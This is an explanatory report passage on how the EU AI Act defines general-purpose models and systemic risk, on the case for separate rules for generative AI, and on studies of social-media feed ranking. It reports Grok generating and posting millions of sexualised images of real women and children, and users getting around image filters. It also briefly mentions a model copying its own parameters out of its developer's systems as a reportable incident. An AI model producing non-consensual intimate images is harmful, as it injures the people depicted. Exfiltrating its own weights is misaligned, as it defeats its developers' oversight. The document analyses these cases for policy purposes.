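The compute condition comes from recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. The recital doesn't specify how much data is large. Training compute combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission admits that it is an imperfect proxy for generality. In its draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the Commission's AI Office judged benchmarks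 still too immature to classify models reliably by testing them directly instead.

For many language models, the guidelines use the estimate introduced earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens (10²³ / (6 × 10⁹)). That is a lot of text for such a small model, but developers do train small models on this scale. The guidelines' annex estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters at 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

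Two of the eight models show that the compute test can depart widely from the recital it is meant to apply. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. The other has only 600 million parameters, well short of the recital's one billion, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold.

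The April 2025 draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. A billion-parameter model reaches that level after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold after removing several small models from its first estimate. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained these models purely for research, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The law firm Freshfields notes that fewer models will now be presumed to qualify than the draft had led people to expect. For example, training a billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the draft threshold but below the final one.

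The output condition exists because language is unusually versatile. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers that no other modality gives models such a wide range of capabilities. Its case for including image and video generators is weaker, and it acknowledges in the guidelines that these typically have a narrower range of uses. They still qualify because a model that can depict whatever a user describes can serve many purposes.

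The draft had also drawn this half of the line differently, around models that generate "text and/or images". A model trained only on speech therefore fell outside the presumption, although the draft said it should still count if benchmarks showed it was as capable as a text model. The final version adds speech to the list. The draft also treated a model trained only on code as narrow. The final guidelines drop that example and count code as text, which leaves open whether programming is one task or many. That question could matter a good deal, because people can use a model that writes programs for almost anything a computer does.

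The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", the model lacks significant generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks. A model that fails it is general-purpose if, again exceptionally, the model has both qualities. These exceptions bring back the problem the criterion was supposed to solve. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that they depend on "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define.

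### Five models under the test

The guidelines work through ten examples. Five of them, all with training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, show how the parts of the test interact.

| Model | Generates a listed output? | Criterion points to | Range of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model of the kind behind a chatbot | Yes, text | General-purpose | Wide | Likely general-purpose |
| Speech transcriber | Yes, text | General-purpose | Narrow | Not general-purpose |
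| Image upscaler | Yes, according to the guidelines | General-purpose | Narrow | Not general-purpose |
| Weather model | No | Not general-purpose | Narrow | Not general-purpose |
| Chess or video-game player | No | Not general-purpose | Narrow | Not general-purpose |

Compute is the same in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the models. Output separates the first three models from the last two, and range of tasks then excludes the transcriber and the upscaler. The last two columns are enough to classify all five correctly. However, "narrow" is stipulated in these examples, whereas a real provider would have to show that its model is narrow.

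The guidelines apply their own criterion inconsistently to the upscaler, a model that increases the resolution of pictures. They say it meets the criterion because it can generate images, but the final wording requires images generated from text, and an upscaler starts from another image. The example is probably left over from the draft, in which any image output was enough. The outcome is the same on either reading, but the mistake shows that even the Commission had trouble saying exactly which kinds of generation should count.

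Six of the ten examples are models that produce content and meet the criterion, but fall outside the rules if they can do only one task. Besides the transcriber and the upscaler, these are a text-to-speech model, a model that repairs damaged pictures, a music generator and a sound-effects generator. The Commission chose its examples to explain the exception, so six in ten is not an estimate of how often the criterion fails in practice. The translation program trained on pairs of sentences would presumably also be excluded, however much computation its training used.

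All six exceptions exclude a model from the rules. The guidelines give no example of the opposite case, a model that fails the criterion but is covered because it is general. The draft gave one, the speech-only model, but that example became unnecessary once speech was added to the list of outputs.

### The duties, and a second threshold

Article 53 gives the provider of any general-purpose model four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including details of the model's design, training data, computation and energy use. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used in training. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

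The first two duties follow from the models' generality, because a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't meet its own obligations without knowing how that model behaves. The two duties on training data exist because developers train on vast amounts of material that may be under copyright. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights and do not charge for it can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

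A firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimate, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that means further training on more than five trillion tokens. Almost nobody fine-tunes on that scale, so nearly all the duties stay with the original maker. A firm that does exceed the limit has to document only its changes.

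Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The 70-billion-parameter model's training compute is 63 times the lower threshold but below the upper one, which it would cross at about 24 trillion training tokens.

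For the lower compute threshold, providers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, while for the upper one they also count computation used for work such as generating private synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the upper threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, which can happen before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as grounds for an exception. Which models count as "most advanced" also changes as the field progresses. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

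Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The European Commission gives two examples of systemic risk: models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and loss of control over autonomous models. Reportable incidents include a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

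This second stage does not depend on what a model generates, but it covers only general-purpose models, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to their most advanced capabilities. Its duties would therefore not apply to a weather model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, or to an equally narrow model of DNA or proteins. The Commission could not designate such models either, since that power is also limited to general-purpose models. Whether a model counts as general-purpose thus matters more than the light duties attached to that status suggest, because a model that does not count is also exempt from the heavier duties.

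### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

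The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The procedure for fines was still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

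Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Compute is attractive as a test mainly because it is easy to check, but so far providers do most of the checking. The attention to OpenAI and Anthropic has also done little to clarify where the lower threshold falls, because their main models write fluent text and perform a very wide range of tasks, so they qualify under any plausible definition.

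### Whether the line is generative, general or both

The argument that the Act draws its line at generality starts with Article 3(63), which mentions breadth but not content. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding and can't change that. In the Commission's examples, breadth decides every case where the two properties conflict, and six kinds of content generator are excluded as a result. The Commission also bases its output condition on generality, since it chose language as the modality it considers to let a model do the most things. On this reading, output is a proxy for breadth, much as compute is, and the exceptions correct the proxy's errors. The European Parliament's researchers similarly write that the Act regulates these models according to their capabilities.

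Those who think the Act separates generative models from others can point out that providers, in practice, check the criterion in the European Commission's guidelines. One of the Commission's short explanations defines a general-purpose model by compute and generated output alone, without mentioning the exceptions. Recital 98 has no output condition. The guidelines added one, which excludes models that the recital would include. The requirement to summarise training data also began in Parliament's text, where it applied to generative AI. No official example shows a model qualifying as general-purpose without producing language, images or video.

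Recital 98, Article 3(63) and the guidelines can lead to different classifications of the same model. Suppose a company trains a five-billion-parameter network on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs and licenses it to other firms, which adapt it to read X-rays, sort recycling, count crops and match faces. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers and does not generate text or images. It should count as general under recital 98, and Article 3(63) probably covers it too, although the company could argue that the separate adaptations perform the tasks and the original network does not. It does not meet the guidelines' criterion, however much compute was used to train it.

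The Act's legal test is generality, and a court would very likely say so. In practice, the Act comes closer to covering only models that are both general and generative, because providers have a reason to invoke only one of the two exceptions. The maker of a speech transcriber that meets the criterion benefits from showing that its model is narrow, and will do so. The maker of the photograph network gains nothing by announcing that its model is general, so the Commission would have to find it on its own. This gap between law and practice is probably small while language models remain by far the most versatile kind. It would grow if developers built comparably broad models that output something else, such as movements for robots.

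## The case for separate rules for generative systems

Whether a law draws its line at generated content or at breadth of ability, legislators need a reason to treat the systems on one side differently. The best case for giving generative AI its own rules has six premises:

1. Some serious harms can occur only if a system produces content.
2. Those harms are now common.
3. Generative systems have no set task, so the audits that lawmakers designed for decision software work poorly on them.
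4. They cause legal disputes, for example over copyright and defamation, that decision software rarely caused.
5. Several firms shape each product, so a law that reaches only the last of them misses the one with the most control.
6. Some harms are too severe or too fast to deal with afterwards, so the law has to act on the technology itself.

Premises 3 to 5 come from Wang and Barocas's paper with Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. They list four differences between the two kinds of AI because they count generality and the difficulty of evaluation separately. They think these differences matter, but they don't accept the conclusion. They think general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation, and that rules should mostly depend on what people use a system for and what happens as a result.

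Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, are closer to accepting separate rules for generative systems. Writing for two American advocacy groups, they want legislators to stop using "AI" as a catch-all and to name particular kinds of system, which they group as generative, automated-decision and biometric. They propose a separate remedy for each harm, such as a criminal offence for fake intimate images or bias tests before a company sells decision software. Their list also shows how hard it is to sort systems this way. Agents that set individual prices appear under generative AI and personalised pricing algorithms under automated decisions, though both can harm shoppers in the same way, by overcharging them.

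### Harms that require generated content

Generative systems can undress someone in a photograph, imitate a daughter's voice on the phone or invent a court judgment, none of which a credit-scoring model can do. For harms like these, the category of generative AI closely matches the systems that can cause them, which is why the EU could define its two recent bans in terms of generated images.

The largest recent case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared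 with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The *New York Times* (Conger and colleagues) ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated 65% from a random sample of 20,000, or about 3 million of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children, and it counted swimwear as revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81%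 of those people appeared to be women.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from them that there were more than 23,000 in total. Because it found so few, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

None of these figures measures consent. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts. Some of the adults may have asked for the edits, and others may not be real people. But if one in twenty of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 90,000 images. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

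One objection is that image generation was not new. "Nudifying" tools had existed for years, but CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the *Times* that they had lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and place inside a large platform. Marsh adds in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok. A rule for generators would not address the platform's role.

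Still, the company could intervene at the generator. When X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell sharply, but only where the restriction applied. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people after X tightened its rules, and that 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on 15 January.

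A second objection is that legislators could prohibit the harm without mentioning the technology. A law against publishing sexual pictures of people without their consent would also cover a picture that someone made by hand in a photo editor. That breadth is a good reason to have such a law, but police and courts would have to apply it to one publisher at a time, after the picture is published. CCDH estimates that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute. Only the provider could have stopped them at that speed, which is a reason to require providers to build in safeguards as well as to ban publication.

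### Counting the incidents

Most published statistics on how common these harms are come from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports and merges those about the same event into one entry. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the entries and attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images. That share excludes chatbots and other text generators. The news site Cybernews similarly found deepfakes in 179 of the 346 incidents recorded in 2025, according to TechRound.

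Before 2023, the systems most often involved in AI incidents included driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those three combined, according to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). Few studies directly compare generative systems with other kinds, but *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) includes one such comparison. Of 261 incidents involving young people, 153 involved generative AI and 108 involved other systems, such as recommendation algorithms and robots.

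*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 generative AI incidents from two databases. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand for what went wrong and who was harmed. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 incidents, or about 40%. Invented facts contributed to 56. Most of the harm fell on people who had never used the system, such as a woman shown in a fake picture or a company defrauded using an AI clone of an executive. By contrast, an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, covering 639 incidents with AI of all kinds, found that most harm was not malicious and usually fell on the person using the system.

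If that contrast is real, it matters for the design of rules, because a warning to the user does not protect other people. But the two studies used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to sort reports, while Li and colleagues read the reports themselves and assumed the worst case when the outcome was unclear. Li and colleagues also found that text generators mostly caused harm in different ways from image, video and audio generators. They conclude that governance has to be specific to the application, which gives little support to a single set of rules for all generative systems.

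A more basic problem is that the databases don't measure how often harm occurs. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) does not use the AI Incident Database to measure volume, because its contents depend on its curators. Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, sorts 148 entries added between May and July 2026 into ten groups in *AI Incident Roundup* and similarly warns readers not to treat the groups' sizes as frequencies. Scams, political media and sexual imagery account for 64 entries, while public-sector decisions, employment and pricing account for 13. However, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton had searched the local press there.

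Each entry also counts as one incident, however many people it affects. Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and this counts the same as a fake poster announcing the death of an Indian film actor.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up and judged within scope. Each filter removes some of the cases that passed the previous one. Suppose, with invented figures, that victims or bystanders notice 80% of harmful fake videos, that 90% of those are blamed on AI and that the press reports half of the ones blamed on AI. Out of 1,000 such videos, the database could then hold 360. If the corresponding figures for wrongful loan refusals are 20%,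 30% and 10%, it could hold 6 out of 1,000.

The real rates are unknown, but it is fairly clear that incident databases overrepresent chatbot failures relative to biased automated decisions. A shocking chatbot reply goes viral, while a rejected tenant may never learn that software was involved. *A pragmatic classification framework* lists chatbot scandals among the incidents most likely to be included and gives bias cases that go through the courts only a moderate chance. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and the harms that journalists choose to report.

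Reporting bias could explain much of the gap between generative and other systems, but it explains less of the growth. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw numbers stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. Adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools moved the turning point earlier, to March 2022, but did not eliminate it. The evidence supports the claim that harms from generated content have become common, but not that they are more common than harms from scoring and ranking. Advocates of separate rules don't strictly need the second claim.

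The MIT tracker also provides some evidence for going beyond rules based on listed uses. It classes 26% of reported incidents as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and 5% as prohibited, which leaves more than two-thirds outside the Act's strictest categories. But legislators can add uses to a list, as the EU has just done for intimate images, without creating a general category for generative AI.

### Systems without a set task

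Software that screens tenants and software that scores loan applicants differ in many ways, but both help someone make a decision about a person. Wang and Barocas argue that regulators can base rules on this shared function. The same demands for fairness, notice and an explanation make sense in each case, so one set of rules can cover both.

A large language model can also screen tenants. It can write children's stories, draft contracts or produce computer code. The stories may contain unsuitable material, the model may leak a client's secrets when drafting a contract, and the code may have security holes. These uses have no single objective in common. According to Wang and Barocas, a legislator who tries to cover them all has to rely on what they do share, mostly technical facts such as the model's size, and ends up with rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

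Evaluation poses the same difficulty. A bank with records of 10,000 past loans can train a scoring model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000, for which it already knows who repaid. The test has a clear target and covers the situations in which the bank will use the model, and an outside auditor with the same data would get the same result. Lawmakers had this kind of test in mind when they began to require audits and impact assessments.

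No such set of 2,000 answers exists for a chatbot in general. Evaluators instead use benchmarks, often multiple-choice questions, that are supposed to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and Barocas consider the link between benchmark scores and performance at real work tenuous, because the questions seldom resemble the work and a new prompt or a little fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour a good deal.

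The 2026 version of their paper gives two American bills as examples of the mismatch. New Mexico's HB 60, introduced in 2025, addressed discrimination in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending through tools like impact assessments. These suit a CV screener, whose maker can compare its results for men and women. The maker of a general language model can't run that comparison for every employer who might use it to read CVs. New York's A6453-B, the bill behind the state's RAISE Act, instead covers very large models, defined by the computation and money spent on training them. Developers would have to judge whether a model creates an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but that risk depends partly on who gets access to the model and what they connect it to. Wang and Barocas had already made this criticism of SB 1047, a similar Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

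The difficulty largely disappears once someone uses the model for a specific task, as a defender of use-based rules could point out. If an employer builds a CV screener on a chatbot, an auditor can test it on old applications like any other screener. The employer would have to test more often, though, because the result may no longer hold after the next change to the prompt. Testing each use also doesn't cover properties that the model has in every product, such as a tendency to explain how to make a nerve agent when asked. Those are worth testing in the original model, because no single deployer is responsible for them.

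### Copyright, defamation and existing law

A company that trains a scoring model on copyrighted text may infringe copyright by making the copies, but the finished model returns only a number. A generative model can also output something very close to the original text, which raises a separate question about the right of reproduction. AI companies face lawsuits over both the training copies and the outputs. Generated text has also led to libel suits, since a language model can output a false claim that a real person committed a crime. A wrong credit score can do as much damage, but the lender doesn't normally publish it.

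Wang and Barocas treat these disputes as a real difference and use them to argue against a single AI law. Copyright courts have spent a long time working out how to tell a new work from a copy. Specialists in defamation, fraud and weapons control have their own doctrines and tolerate different levels of risk. A statute meant to govern everything generative AI does would cover all these fields, and its drafters would probably know less about each than the people already working in it.

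This objection is strong, but existing law often fails because the injured person lacks evidence. A novelist can't easily prove copyright infringement, for example, if the developer keeps its training data secret and she can't tell whether it includes her books. A duty to publish a summary of the training data, such as California and the EU now impose, addresses this problem and leaves the courts to decide whether the developer infringed. The new disputes therefore justify some disclosure duties for generative models, but not a separate legal code.

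### Responsibility for a shared product

A general model has more organizations in its supply chain than a task-specific one, but Wang and Barocas point out that the law can, in principle, handle long supply chains. In American product liability, an injured customer can hold every firm in the chain of sale liable, and the firms then settle among themselves who pays.

Under the component parts doctrine, a firm that supplies one part of a larger product is liable only if the part itself is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the firm took a substantial part in that work. This test may be hard to apply to a fine-tuned model, because the original model may no longer exist as a separate part that an engineer could remove and examine, as they could a brake pad. It is also unclear what a European regulator should do about a local firm that adapts a model if a foreign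 developer trained that model unlawfully on Europeans' personal data.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each organisation take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information, access or ability to do something useful, or much more than others in the chain. For instance, the original developer would look for dangerous abilities before release, and a hospital would check how the finished product performs on its own patients. This supports separate duties for the few firms at the top of the chain. Wang and Barocas agree that these firms should not escape responsibility, since they control systems on which everyone else depends.

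However, the Grok episode fits this premise badly. A single corporate group, not a dispersed set of actors, made the model, ran the account that posted the images and owned the platform on which they appeared.

In many other cases, nobody knows who belongs to the chain. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a fraudulent advertisement appears on Facebook, reporters can name Facebook but usually not the tool that made the video. Where Li and colleagues could identify the model behind a nudification tool, it was an open-source one such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and alter. A legal duty on the original maker would do little about copies already in circulation. It could still make the next model harder to misuse, but that would help only if abusers didn't stay with the old one.

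### Generative or general-purpose

In June 2025 Wang and Barocas called their two kinds of AI "predictive" and "generative". In the March 2026 version they call them "task-specific" and "general-purpose". The new names fit their definition better, because even in 2025 they separated systems by whether developers had built them for a particular task. They also admitted in a 2025 footnote that several pairs of terms were in use without any consensus. The four differences are in both versions, so the new names don't signal a retreat from them. Nor do the names prove that a definition by output is useless, because Wang and Barocas never defined generative AI that way.

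The new names do make it easier to see what the four differences depend on. A chatbot produces text and can do many tasks, but two of the earlier systems have only one of these properties. The translation program produces text but only translates. Other firms adapt the photograph network to many tasks, such as reading X-rays or counting crops, but it produces no text or pictures.

| Difference | Translation program | Photograph network |
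|---|---|---|
| Many uses with no common aim | No | Yes |
| No set task to test | No | Yes |
| Output that can infringe copyright or defame | Yes | No |
| Several firms between maker and user | Rarely | Yes |

Three of the four differences depend on how broad a system is. Only the legal disputes arise from the content it produces. For example, an unauthorised translation of a novel can infringe copyright, and a bad translation of a news story can libel someone. Premises 3 and 5 therefore support regulating general-purpose models, and they support rules for generative AI only to the extent that the two groups overlap. The argument sounds more convincing than it is because that overlap is currently large.

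### When a law may aim at the technology

Wang and Barocas generally prefer technology-neutral law, which governs what people do and the results, whatever tools they use. Their main example of the danger of technology-specific law is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which seed producers avoided by changing their technique. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls the results of such avoidance "perverse innovations", because they satisfy the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

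A lender could do something similar under a law on generative AI. If its chatbot writes refusal letters and the law attaches costly duties to generated text, the lender could instead have a scoring model pick one of twenty letters written by its staff. Applicants would get the same refusals for the same reasons, but the lender would no longer have a generative system. Evasion is harder when the generated content is itself the harm. A firm that sells fake nude pictures can't replace its image generator with a classifier, because a classifier doesn't produce pictures.

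Wang and Barocas do allow some rules that aim at the technology. They would let a regulator use a technical proxy, such as a model's size or abilities, only if three conditions hold:

- technology-neutral rules have proved impractical for the risk in question;
- the risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the existence and design of the technology;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

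Their example for the first condition is nuclear safety. Lawsuits after a meltdown would come too late, so governments control access to nuclear materials and prescribe how to run a plant. They think catastrophic risk from AI may call for similar controls, although that depends on whether the risk comes from generative systems.

Their example for the second condition is fake intimate images. The injury is immediate, easy to inflict and well documented, and a law could require image generators to include filters that block sexual images with the features of real people. They concede that users have so far found ways around the filters. Such a requirement could plausibly also meet the other two conditions, because criminal penalties and takedown orders come too late for many victims, and the main drawback is that a filter will sometimes refuse a legitimate picture.

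A law covering generative AI as a whole would have much more trouble meeting the second condition, because a story writer and a voice cloner don't pose the same risk. The conditions also don't favour rules for generative systems in particular. Wang and Barocas illustrate the third condition with facial recognition, which matches faces and generates no content. Some scholars want to ban it outright, and some American states and cities already restrict it.

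## Recommender systems

A recommender selects and orders items for each user, most of them made by other people. Like facial recognition, it usually produces no content of its own. Facebook alone had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020 (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*), and software determined which posts each of them saw first.

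### How a platform ranks a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. In the accompanying documentation, X (2026) describes a process with four main steps:

1. The system gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from the rest of the network, where a model searches for posts that match the user's past behaviour.
2. For each candidate, another model predicts the probability of 15 reactions, including a like, a reply, a pause to read, a block and a report to moderators.
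3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.
4. It sorts the candidates by score and shows the user those at the top.

Filters also remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors before scoring, and spam and violent material afterwards. The core of the process is one formula:

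score = Σ wᵢ · p(reactionᵢ | user, post)

Each probability in the sum has the form p(y|x), so the ranking model is discriminative in the statistical sense. The company chooses the weights, w. In an invented example, either of two posts could appear at the top of a user's feed, and only three reactions count toward the ranking.

| | Friend's holiday photo | Angry post about an election |
|---|---|---|
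| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Probability of a report | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score if a reply has weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Score if a reply has weight 5 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Suppose a like always has weight 1 and a report weight −10. If a reply also has weight 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.10 and comes first. If an engineer raises the weight of a reply to 5, the angry post scores 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.22 and overtakes it. The order reverses once the weight passes about 2.3, although the posts, the model and its predictions stay the same. Someone has to choose this weight, which is part of the system and not the model, like the spam threshold in the two offices.

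Twitter published its weights in 2023, separately from its code because it changed them too often to keep them there. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, considered the formula the most important thing the company had revealed. He pointed out that outsiders could do little with the rest, since the company could not release the trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy. X's documentation for the 2026 version identifies which weights are positive and which are negative, but not their values.

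### What people see

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test changes to what people saw on its platforms. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, while Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from politically like-minded sources further down.

Other researchers studied Twitter and X using their own browser extensions and surveys. Two studies compared the company's own ranking with a chronological feed: *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024)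 moved hostile political posts up or down in the feed.

| Study | Participants | Period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users | Three months in 2020 | Ranked or chronological feed |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | Three months in 2020 | Normal feed, or about a third less from like-minded sources |
| Milli and colleagues | 806 Twitter users | February 2023 | First ten posts in the ranked and chronological feeds |
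| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | Seven weeks in summer 2023 | Ranked or chronological feed |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | Ten days in summer 2024 | Normal feed, or one with fewer or more hostile political posts |

There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see. Milli and colleagues had each participant rate about twenty posts without knowing which feed they came from. Posts in Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary), and more partisan hostility, by 0.24 SD. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The chronological feed contained only posts from accounts the participant followed, so participants' choice of whom to follow does not explain the gap.

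Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%.

Ranking does not always make a feed worse, and the effect of a recommender depends heavily on what its designers design it to prioritize. On Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, although on Facebook it also showed them less content with uncivil language. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a third that demoted extremely prolific users and posts likely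 to be toxic. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues preferred the engagement-ranked feed overall by only 0.06 SD, and they liked its political posts 0.18 SD less than those in the chronological feed. This is weak support for the defence that engagement-based ranking gives people what they want. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also found that the content of X's feed conflicts with the values its users say they hold. According to Stanford University's summary of that work (2026), platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. Engagement is thus itself a proxy for what people want, and it has the usual errors, since people also reply to things they wish they had not seen.

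Asking users directly has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by what participants said they wanted, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the participant's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The reordering used only about twenty posts per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform choosing from all its posts might do better.

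### What people think and feel

The evidence on attitudes is weaker. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% and found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Guess and colleagues also found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge, although people spent much less time on the platforms. For several years these results were the best reason to think that feeds affect politics less than critics feared.

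Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta researchers may have found null results because they took a ranked feed away from people who were already used to one. On X, about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so Gauthier and colleagues could also test the effect of starting to use a ranked feed.

Among these roughly 1,200 people, those assigned to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the other way, from ranked to chronological, had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

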